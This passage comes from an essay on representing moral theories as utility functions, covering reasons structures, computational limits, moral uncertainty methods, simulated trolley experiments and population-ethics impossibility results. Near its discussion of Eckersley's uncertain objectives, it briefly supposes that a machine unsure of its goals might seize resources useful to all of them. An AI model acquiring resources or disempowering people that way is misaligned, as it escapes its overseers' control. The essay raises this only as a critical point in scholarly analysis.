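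A reasons structure can match these pairwise verdicts by adding the property "disrespectful", which the third option has only when curing the dying person is also possible. Any set of properties that lacks "disrespectful" outweighs any set that includes it. If both sets have it or both lack it, more wellbeing outweighs less. This weighing relation is transitive even though the pairwise verdicts form a cycle. It also gives an answer when all three options are available, which is to save the 10,000 people.

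But if every property may count, a reasons structure is as unrestricted as a utility function. "Being the medium piece on this particular plate" is a property too, and with enough properties like that we can again reproduce any verdicts. Dietrich and List therefore argue that we first have to decide which properties could matter. A limited list does exclude some theories. For example, if the list leaves out plate colour, no reasons structure can forbid taking the medium piece from a blue plate and permit taking it from a white one when everything else is the same.

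### The same verdicts for different reasons

Two people can agree about what is permissible in every possible case and still disagree about why. For example, two versions of ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests, give identical verdicts for different reasons. One holds that Anna's wellbeing matters when Anna chooses, and Ben's matters when Ben chooses. The other holds that the same thing always matters, namely the chooser's own wellbeing.

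Dietrich and List call a theory universalist if *N* gives the same set of properties in every context, and relativist if the set varies. The first version of egoism is relativist and the second is universalist. Dietrich and List prove that every relativist theory in their format has a universalist counterpart with the same verdicts, though the counterpart may need properties that depend on the context, as "the chooser's own wellbeing" does. So even if we knew every correct verdict, we could not tell from the verdicts alone whether morality is universalist or relativist in this sense.

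They compare this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's problem of rival scientific theories that fit the same observations. Ptolemy's astronomy and sun-centred astronomy are an example.

Baumann reaches the same conclusion by reversing the procedure for consequentializing. To "deontologize" utilitarianism, we write a separate command for each of its verdicts, such as "don't kill Jones". The philosopher Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar list as a shopping list, and Baumann agrees that nobody would recognise such a list as a moral theory. He suggests grouping the commands under more general duties and then adding an explanation. For example, a Kantian could keep the utilitarian verdicts but explain them by holding that we treat people as ends in themselves exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximising total utility.

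This makes it hard to argue that consequentializing turns everyone into a consequentialist, because by the same argument deontologizing would turn everyone into a Kantian. Baumann admits that the method is still rough, and it does not work with every explanation of what makes acts right. Someone who thinks acts are right because they benefit a chosen people cannot reach the same verdicts as utilitarianism, which sometimes requires those people to suffer for the sake of others.

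Dreier replies that only the verdicts matter, and that a theory and its translation differ only in notation. On his view, they disagree no more than two people who measure the same temperature as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. If he is right, the missing reasons are no loss. But he concedes that most people find the claim about notation hard to believe, even harder than the claim that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent.

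Frances Kamm's view that people are inviolable, which Schroeder uses as an example, poses a difficulty for Dreier. Kamm holds that each person has a status that makes it wrong to harm her to save others. Violating someone cannot make her any less inviolable. A utility function can count violations as bad, and perhaps match all of Kamm's verdicts, but the badness of violations is not her reason for them. Dreier could also write her reason into the outcomes, but Baumann finds this unconvincing because the consequentialist would then have to claim something Kamm rejects while insisting that they agree.

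Reasons also matter when a theory turns out to be wrong about something. Suppose the guest realises that taking the largest piece is fine if the host has baked far too much. If the rule against taking it was meant to leave enough for others, the guest should probably also reconsider the rule about the last glass of wine, but perhaps not if the aim was to avoid looking greedy. Someone with only a list of verdicts can correct the entry about the cake but has no guide to which other entries should change.

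A reasons structure can record such reasons, but it does not show which ones are correct. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, a structure in which only the cup's colour matters predicts the same preference. Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List do not explain why the taste counts rather than the colour. They could answer that a property counts if it is the person's reason, but then their theory takes reasons for granted instead of explaining them. Schwarz also thinks that cases like the cake need only finer descriptions of the options, not a set of relevant properties that varies with the context.

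### The size of a ranking

The utility format leaves the whole content of a moral theory for someone to fill in, and we can measure how much content that is. A ranking of *n* futures without ties is one of *n*! possible orders, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Specifying one of these orders takes log₂(*n*!) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is about 22 bits for 10 futures and about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte, for 1,000.

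By the same measure, writing the menu into the option can require much more information. Ten futures form 1,013 menus with at least two futures each. A ranking of the futures settles the verdict for all of these menus with the same 22 bits. If each menu can have any verdict that permits at least one option, recording the verdicts takes about 5,000 bits. The rule "Never take the largest piece" doesn't follow any ranking of the pieces either, but it gives a verdict for every possible plate of cake in five words.

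General principles save even more space as the number of futures grows. Suppose futures differ in 30 features, each either present or absent. There are then more than a billion possible futures, and an arbitrary ranking of them takes about 31 billion bits to store, or nearly 4 gigabytes. If we instead give each feature a weight and rank futures by the total weight of the features they have, we need to store only 30 weights of 64 bits each, or 1,920 bits.

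The drawback is that each respect must then count the same amount whatever else is true. Dietrich and List call theories that meet this condition atomistic, and theories that don't holistic. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who defends holism, argues that an act's illegality is usually a reason against it but can be a reason in favour, for example when the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Adding a weight for every pair of respects would allow for some such cases and raise the total to about 30,000 bits.

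Most rankings have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rankings. Fewer than one ranking in 500 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary ranking. Anyone who hopes to write morality as a compact function is therefore assuming that it is one of these rare rankings.

*Fake Utility Functions* argues that human values do not have such a structure. It says they have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that reproduces them is long. A mother's love for her daughter, for instance, does not follow from a more basic value. This is good evidence that people's motives are complicated, but a utilitarian can reply that what is right may be simpler than what people want. A utilitarian who wants to write the function down still has to define wellbeing, though, and the definition may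 need many of the same details.

### Finding the best option

A function that is short enough to write down may still be too slow to use. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad were the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, a diner could take everything that tasted good and leave the rest. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and yet disgusting together. If any combination can have its own taste, the diner has to consider all 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads from *n* ingredients. With 30 ingredients and one salad a second, this takes 34 years. With 60, it takes about 37 billion years, or 37 years for a computer that tries a billion salads a second.

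A government that chooses among 30 policies faces the same difficulty if each policy's effects depend on the others. Real policies usually interact in ways that a clever method can exploit, but even that method may still be too slow. Many such problems are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

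Stenseke examines the problems a machine would have to solve to follow consequentialism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics, including predicting consequences, applying general rules and learning from experience. Most of these problems are intractable, and some are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

The word "perfect" matters because the results mostly concern methods that must find the exact answer in every case, including the worst one. Stenseke points out that many problems with no fast exact method have a fast method that comes within a known distance of the best answer. The results therefore don't rule out machines that usually choose well. A person who tried to follow the same theories exactly would also face the same problems.

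Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe the compromises that limited computing power forces on anyone who evaluates futures. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that someone keeps track of, plus the number of connections between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that they look. In their simple model, the cost of an evaluation must stay within a budget *B*:

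$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \le B$$

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. When the budget is large, the greatest possible depth is roughly proportional to $b^{-1/p}$. If *p* is 2, for example, someone who keeps track of four times as much can look only half as far ahead. The model is an assumption, and an optimistic one, because it leaves out the worst cases of the search for the best plan. With ten possible acts at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans to compare.

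Their main example shows how a short horizon can reverse a verdict. A moderator of an online network can sanction two extremists, or can also sanction the one person who connects them to two moderate users. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. The moderator's utility function penalises polarisation and disagreement, so all the scores are negative:

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
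|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, while one who looks ten steps ahead spares the connector, which is better in the long run. Too little breadth can be just as harmful. If the moderator's model puts the connector and the extremists in a single group, the moderator must treat them alike, and looking further ahead does not help. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers, so the example shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

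They then interpret the main moral theories as ways of saving effort. Rules reduce the number of acts to consider, while virtues replace calculation with trained habits. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object to an act, look far ahead but consider only a few people. They call these descriptions caricatures, and the descriptions do omit many defenders' reasons for holding the theories. If a rule against lying only saves computing time, it should allow exceptions once a faster computer can identify the lies that do more good than harm, but a Kantian would still reject those lies.

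## Combining many moral views in one function

Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism or Kantian ethics is right may want a single function that gives weight to both, instead of a separate function for each. Philosophers call being unsure in this way moral uncertainty, and it can remain even when the person knows all the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows that it would buy either a pleasant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

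Their default answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing an option, according to a particular theory. Alice also has a credence in each theory, meaning a probability that the theory is right. To score an option, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. If the options are futures and theory *i* has the function $u_i$ and credence $c_i$, the combined function is

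$$U(F) = \sum_i c_i\,u_i(F)$$

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in one theory and 0.1 in another:

| Future | Theory 1 (credence 0.9) | Theory 2 (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 10.9 |

B wins, although she is 90% sure that A is better. Giving weight to the less likely theory can be sensible. In a case from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, option X scores 10 on one theory and −10 on another, Y scores 9 on both, and Z scores −10 and 10. With a credence of 0.51 in the first theory and 0.49 in the second, the expected scores are 0.2 for X, 9 for Y and −0.2 for Z. Someone who followed only the likelier theory would choose X and accept a 49% chance of doing something terrible, even though Y is almost as good on that theory and much better on the other.

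### Finding a common unit

B's win depends on treating one unit of theory 1 as equal to one unit of theory 2, but the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary. If we divide theory 2's scores by 100, B's total falls to 1.0 and A wins. Moving a theory's zero point doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every future's total. In this example, B wins only if the gap between A and B on theory 2 is more than nine times the gap on theory 1.

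MacAskill and colleagues answer that many moral theories share a universal scale of choiceworthiness, which doesn't belong to any one of them. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) illustrates the appeal of this view with a person who has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. It seems natural to say that the lie matters much more if Kant is right than the awkwardness does if the utilitarians are right, so the person should tell the truth. The universal scale makes such comparisons meaningful, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the numbers, and for many pairs of theories people have no clear intuition to start from.

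Where theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In the example, theory 1's scores lie 0.5 on either side of their average, and theory 2's lie 50 on either side of theirs. After rescaling, and measured from the average, A scores 1 and B scores −1 on theory 1, and the reverse on theory 2. A's weighted total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and B's is −0.8, so A wins.

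With two options, scaling turns every preference, however strong, into the same pair of numbers, so the preference with more credence always wins. Adding a third option can change the result even if nobody would choose it. Suppose a future C is added that scores −100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. C accounts for nearly all the variance on theory 1, so the scaled gap between A and B on that theory shrinks from 2 to about 0.02. The gap on theory 2 is about 2.1, so B now wins.

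A single ranking of futures can't put A above B when C is unavailable and B above A when C is available. We can restore a single function by measuring the variance once, over a fixed set of possible futures, but someone then has to choose the set and decide how much each future counts. Baker reports that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to measure the variance over the options available in each choice.

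### Fanaticism

Measuring moral theories in a common unit can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory with hardly any credence determines the choice because the stakes are so high if it is true. Baker imagines someone with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which one option scores 10 and another scores 5. Her remaining credence of 0.00001 is in a theory on which the same options score 5 and 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so she has to choose the second option even though she is almost certain it is worse.

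MacAskill and colleagues reply that expected value leads to the same trouble when people are uncertain about ordinary facts, so the best solution for factual uncertainty will probably also be the best for moral uncertainty. Baker argues that the known solutions do not carry over easily. Some decision theorists put an upper limit on a person's utility function. But nobody can impose such a limit on a moral theory that lacks one, such as total utilitarianism, which holds that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last.

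Another approach is to leave the theories unchanged and pass their scores through a bounded function. Baker tries 100·tanh(*x*/100), which never exceeds 100. The moderate option then wins by 9.97 to 5. But the function also removes real differences. Suppose one option is better by 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.49, and the other is better by 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.51. Both gaps become almost exactly 100, so the second option wins, which seems wrong. Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a bound at all, and the stakes look far higher if there shouldn't be one.

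A third proposal is to ignore theories we know are false. Baker responds with what MacAskill and colleagues call amplifications. On the universal scale, multiplying all of a theory's scores by a trillion produces a different theory that reaches the same verdicts for the same reasons. Any example that counts against the amplified theory counts equally against the original.

Baker's argument shows that we can't rule out amplified theories, but not how much credence they deserve. If each tenfold amplification is a hundred times less likely than the one before, each contributes a tenth as much as the last, and the total stays modest. The argument doesn't exclude such credences, but it is hard to see what would justify that rate over a slower one that lets the amplified theories dominate.

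Variance scaling prevents fanaticism, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. He considers someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding ethics of giving and in Dudeism, a religion based on a film character, which advises people to take it easy. Scaling gives both the same influence over her time and money, although intuitively Singer's view should get much more. This is a good objection to making all theories equally important overall, but scaling need not ignore stakes entirely. If we measure the variance over many situations, a theory can still have more influence in those where, by its own standards, an unusual amount is at stake.

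*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes two other rules. One ranks options by their median score across theories, and the other by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. In the first example, the median score is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the theory with a credence of 0.1 can't decide the ranking. But the median rule also ranks X above the safe option Y, because a theory with 51% of the credence determines every median on its own.

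### Voting, bargaining and sharing

Several rival methods need no common unit. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare them using Kira, who is choosing her dinner and divides her credence among four theories:

| Is it permissible? | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates' welfare counts too (30%) | All animals' welfare counts (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
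|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the theory with the most credence and eats the pie. Under My Favourite Option, she eats the linguine because it has the highest chance of being permissible, 50%. Expected choiceworthiness probably favours the curry, since a slightly less enjoyable meal matters little compared with killing an animal that counts morally.

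My Favourite Theory gives a single ranking of futures, but only by adopting the favourite theory's ranking. Its result also depends on how we count theories. If someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, but divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, her favourite theory is egoism, because each version gets only 9%. My Favourite Option avoids this by adding the credences of versions that agree, but it does not give a single ranking, because its choice between two futures can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose three theories, with credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, favour futures A, B and C respectively, and the last two both rank A lowest. When all three futures are available, the method picks A. If C is unavailable, it picks B, because the theories that prefer B to A have a combined credence of 60%.

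A moral parliament replaces the calculation with an imagined negotiation. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea as a metaphor. In Newberry and Ord's version, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, who trade votes and look for compromises before voting. Newberry and Ord suggest that each option should then win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A theory with 40% of the delegates then has a 40% chance of getting its preferred option, which gives the majority a reason to offer those delegates a deal. If there is no deal, the outcome is a lottery. A function that ranks lotteries by expected utility cannot rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, so the parliament is not maximising such a function.

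Bargaining theory makes the negotiation more precise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution named after the mathematician John Nash. It chooses the option that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(u_i - d_i\big)^{c_i}$$

where $d_i$ is theory *i*'s score for the disagreement point, the outcome if the negotiations fail. Changing a theory's unit multiplies the product by the same amount for every option, so no common unit is necessary. Suppose two equally credible theories each give 1 to their own favourite future and 0 to the other's, and that disagreement is worth 0 to both. Each future gets a product of 0, while an even lottery between them gets 0.5. The method again prefers a lottery to both its prizes, which violates the independence axiom.

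It is also unclear what the disagreement point should be, since there is no real negotiation to fail. The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. The published version leaves open whether bargaining is better than a form of expected choiceworthiness that scales the theories.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can favour giving everything to one cause, even when a donor is unsure which moral theory is right. The Happier Lives Institute's paper describes a banker who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Suppose each theory counts a dollar to its preferred cause as five times as good as a dollar to the other, and the units are comparable. Giving *h*% of her donations to health and the rest to the future then has an expected choiceworthiness of 260 + 0.8*h*.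 This is highest when she gives everything to health, even though a 60/40 split seems fair.

Nash bargaining supports the 60–40 division if both theories value money at a constant rate and failure to agree leads to a lottery weighted by credence. But if the value of health donations rises only with the square root of the amount, health's share falls to about 50%, because risk aversion weakens a theory's bargaining position. The Happier Lives Institute's paper instead treats each theory as owning a share of the banker's resources. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also divides resources in proportion to credence before bargaining begins.

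Sharing can conflict with any ranking of the final amounts. With $100 and no other donors, the banker gives $60 to health and $40 to the future. If somebody else has given $40 to health and she has $60, she gives $36 to health and $24 to the future, bringing the totals to $76 and $24. She could have reached either pair of totals in both cases. A function of whole histories can represent her choices only if it takes account of who gave the money.

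| Method | Does it give one ranking of futures? |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness with fixed units | Yes, and of lotteries |
| Variance scaling over the available options | No, because an extra option can reverse the order |
| Median score | Yes, for futures that are certain |
| My Favourite Theory | Yes, but only one theory counts |
| My Favourite Option | No, for the same reason as variance scaling |
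| Parliament with proportional chances | No, because it may choose a lottery over its prizes |
| Nash bargaining | Only with a fixed disagreement point, and not by averaging over lotteries |
| Dividing resources | Only if histories include who owned what |

### Experiments with simulated trolleys

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) was an early attempt to train machines on such compromises. Agents moved around a small grid on which a runaway trolley was heading for *X* people. An agent could divert the trolley towards one bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian score was minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score, representing a theory of duties, counted only harm that the agent caused, so doing nothing scored 0 and using the switch scored −1.

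They compared two voting rules. In Nash voting, a separate program voted on behalf of each theory, and the programs learned by competing with each other. Each had the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and its votes counted in proportion to the theory's credence. In variance voting, the agent scaled each theory's scores by their average variance over the situations it might meet, then added up the scores for each action, weighted by credence. This rule involved no strategic voting.

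With a single trolley, the number of people on the track, *X*, did not affect the result of Nash voting. Each program spent its whole budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with more credence won whether *X* was 2 or very large. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how serious the second would be, the programs saved some votes, and the result became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes in both cases.

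A second experiment added a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, because it picked the top-ranked action of whichever theory had more credence, but variance voting often diverted it. If *X* is 5 and we take the variance over these three actions, both theories have the same variance, and diverting the trolley wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

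Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a button that would harm a great many people. Pressing it scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so neither theory would ever favour it. But the button increased the utilitarian variance more than the deontological variance, as future C did for theory 1, and in many cases the agent did nothing where it would otherwise have used the switch. The button had no such effect on Nash voting.

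Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It implies that if a voting rule uses only the voters' rankings of three or more options, always respects unanimity and is never affected by irrelevant options, one voter must be a dictator. Both researchers suspected that no rule would be best everywhere. Once the variances settle, variance voting amounts to maximising a single weighted sum of rewards, so the agent ends up with one function, though that function is different in a world with the button. The grids were tiny and the researchers supplied every score, so the experiments compare ways of combining theories but provide little evidence about whether a machine could recognise harm.

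The credences in those experiments did not depend on which action the agent was evaluating. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that they should. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need if a military blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. For each action, Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence of theories that rely on such forecasts, then rescale the credences to add up to 1.

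In one version, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which uses a rule where one applies and calculates otherwise. The left-hand room scores higher than the right-hand room under both theories, by 1 to 0 under act utilitarianism and 4 to 3 under the two-level theory. Both theories rely on the forecast for the left-hand room, so the credences don't change and the total score, weighted by credence, is 2.2. For the right-hand room, the two-level theory has a reliable rule, which raises its credence to about 0.87 and brings the total to about 2.61, so the robot goes right even though both theories score the left-hand room higher.

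Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a wide class of methods, and they defend it as a form of Simpson's paradox. Women at the University of California, Berkeley, had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the robot's choice. An unreliable forecast about insulin is a reason to revise each theory's score for saving the insulin, but it is not evidence that the two-level theory is correct, let alone that it is correct about one room but not the other.

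### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

Even a perfect method of weighing theories can't satisfy moral conditions that contradict each other. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* finds such contradictions in population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. Ranking futures by total wellbeing leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Ranking by average wellbeing can favor adding a few tortured people over adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else.

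The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking avoids all such conclusions. The simplest of the theorems that Eckersley reports has four conditions:

- *Quality*: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality aversion*: for any well-off group, there is a larger, worse-off group such that giving everyone in both the same welfare, anywhere between the two levels, is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
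- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations have the same size, and one is equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

To see the clash, let P be the population that the quality condition describes, and suppose it has a million people:

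| Population | Welfare |
|---|---|
| P | A million people at 100 |
| Q | The million at 101, and *m* more people at 1 |
| R | A million plus *m* people, all at 2 |
| S | A million plus *m* people, all at 3 |

R is at least as good as Q by inequality aversion, if we choose a suitable *m*. S is better than R by egalitarian dominance, and P is at least as good as S by the quality condition. So P is better than Q. But Q comes from P by making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare, so dominance addition implies that Q is not worse than P.

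Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an exact objective function. Learning the function from human judgements or using a weighted sum of moral theories would not help, because the result would still be a complete ranking, which has to violate one of the conditions. Some philosophers reject a condition. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

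He proposes uncertain objectives instead, one kind of which is an incomplete ranking. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must be left open, because if only one were missing, transitivity would fill it in. But an incomplete ranking still doesn't satisfy all four conditions, because the contradiction between them never relied on completeness. It only avoids ranking options in the opposite order to the one required by the conditions it fails.

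Incompleteness also makes it harder to act well. Suppose a machine ranks S above R but can't compare P with either. If it treats uncompared options as equally acceptable, it may exchange S for P and later P for R, leaving the same number of people as at the start, all worse off. To prevent this, it would have to take its earlier options into account. Eckersley calls deciding how to act the largest difficulty with this approach. His suggestions include asking a human, choosing at random and doing nothing, but he considers none of them ideal.

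The other kind of uncertain objective assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. Eckersley proves that, for cycles of any length, at least one of the *n* + 1 conditions must be violated with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) or more.

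Suppose the machine reaches the minimum by giving a probability of 25% to each of four rankings, each violating a different condition. It then gives a probability of 75% to each of the claims that Q is at least as good as P, that R is at least as good as Q, that S is better than R and that P is at least as good as S. A machine that always moved to the option more likely to be better would go from P to Q to R to S and back to P. If it averaged the utilities from the four rankings, it would again have a single complete ranking, with the same violations. Eckersley proposes that the machine ask for supervision unless one option is ahead by a wide enough margin. This avoids both outcomes, but it leaves the hard cases to people who face the same contradiction.

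The theorem is therefore a problem for any person or machine that wants a transitive ranking satisfying all four conditions, whether or not the ranking uses numbers. The better argument for uncertain objectives is that a machine with one is less likely to impose a disputed answer. Eckersley goes further and conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and a machine unsure which of several goals is right might still seize resources that would help with all of them.

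### How far apart moral functions can be

Moral views can disagree widely even about futures that almost everyone would welcome. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) compares views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 1. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. The main test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live very happy and free lives on or near a restored Earth, with very little suffering.

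On a view that values each additional flourishing life as much as the last, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one twenty-billionth of what was possible. On a view with an upper limit on value, common-sense utopia might instead be worth 0.8.

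An upper limit doesn't always make a view easier to satisfy. Suppose a view adds up good and bad things separately, with the same limit on each total. Suppose also that one star system of common-sense utopia contains enough good to get more than halfway to the limit. One star system of equally intense bad things would then get more than halfway to the limit for bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could therefore devote all but one part in 10²² of its resources to good things and still be worth less than 0.5.

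Views also differ about what is good. A universe of blissful minds without friendship or knowledge might be close to ideal for a hedonist and nearly worthless to someone who thinks wellbeing requires those things. Forethought argues that on most plausible views, only a narrow range of futures is near the best, partly because one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. In a toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only one future in a thousand then scores above about 0.48, and three quarters score below 0.034. These scores are low largely because the factors are multiplied. If they were averaged, a typical future would score about 0.5.

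When views are this far apart, the choice of a common unit can determine what to do. Forethought considers someone who divides her credence equally among three views:

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

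A safe policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. With the units in the table, the safe policy has an expected value of about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

But the first and third views both count bad things without limit, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. That means multiplying the first view's numbers by 10,000, which makes the safe policy worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. The multiplication doesn't change how any view ranks futures or lotteries. Under variance scaling, Forethought finds the safe policy only slightly better than the ambitious one.

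Forethought rejects the units in the table because they depend on how much humanity could achieve. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who always set the best feasible future at 1 would have had to cut the unlimited view's influence on familiar choices by a factor of a billion, merely because of this discovery. Variance scaling avoids this only if she keeps calculating the variance from the probabilities she had before the discovery.

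## What it means for a moral function to be adaptable

A function that combines several moral views reflects how likely each view seems at a particular time. People keep learning and arguing, so a function meant to guide them for a long time has to adapt. But "adaptable" can mean at least four things, and only one of them involves changing the function.

Suppose a town owns a valley. It can flood the valley for a reservoir or give it to a nature trust, and it cannot undo either choice. On the human view, only people matter, so the reservoir is worth 10 and the trust 0. On the animal view, wild animals matter too, and so many live in the valley that the trust is worth 10 and the reservoir 0. Both views measure value in the same unit.

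### Four kinds of adaptability

A responsive function gives different verdicts in different circumstances. If act *a* in situation *s* leads to the future *F*(*a*, *s*), the best act is

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a\, u(F(a,s))$$

This act can vary with *s* while *u* stays the same. The circumstances can include what people value. For example, let

$$u(F) = \sum_i h_i(F)$$

where $h_i(F)$ measures how far *F* fulfils what person *i* values in *F*. If the people who live near the valley in 2100 love sailing, the reservoir scores higher, and if they love walking in the woods, the trust does. Nobody has to edit the function when tastes change, because it never mentioned sailing or woods. (People may also love sailing only because somebody persuaded them to, which is a separate problem.)

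A learning function starts with fixed credences in several candidate functions and updates them as evidence comes in. Let $c_i$ be the starting credence in view *i*, $P(E \mid i)$ the probability of finding evidence *E* if view *i* is right, and $E_F$ all the moral evidence that turns up in *F*. Then

$$U(F) = \sum_i c_i(E_F)\,u_i(F), \qquad c_i(E) = \frac{c_i\,P(E \mid i)}{\sum_j c_j\,P(E \mid j)}$$

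Suppose the town gives each view 50% credence and commissions a report that has an 80% chance of supporting the right one. If the report supports the animal view, the credence in that view rises to 80%. A history with this report is worth 8 if the town chooses the trust and 2 if it builds the reservoir. If the report supports the human view, building the reservoir is worth 8 and choosing the trust is worth 2. The town's decision depends on the report, but the function ranked all four kinds of history before the report was written.

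An option-keeping function gives extra value to futures in which choices stay open:

$$u(F) = w(F) + k\,n(F)$$

Here *w* covers everything else that matters, *n* is the number of years for which the choice stays open, and *k* is a positive constant. Suppose the town is certain of the human view, each year of delay lowers the reservoir's value by 1, and *k* is 2. Building the reservoir after *n* years is then worth 10 − *n* + 2*n*, or 10 + *n*, which rises with every year of delay, so the town never builds it. A bonus for keeping a choice open can therefore stop the town from ever making that choice.

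Replacement means that a different function takes over:

$$u_{t+1} = R(u_t, E_t)$$

*R* stands for whatever picks the successor, such as a vote, an argument or an accident. Suppose the council is certain of the human view, but next year's voters elect a council that is certain of the animal view. The new council gives the valley to the trust, an outcome the old function scores at 0.

We can check whether a function has changed by writing down, at the start, the plan it ranks highest, with an instruction for every way events might go. Agents that respond to new circumstances, learn from evidence or keep their options open later follow that plan, because it already covers the circumstances, the evidence and the reasons for delay. The new council does not follow the old council's plan, which was to build the reservoir whoever won the election, so its function is different. One could invent a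 function that matches both councils' choices, as one could for any set of verdicts, but neither council holds it, since the old council sees nothing good in the new council's decision.

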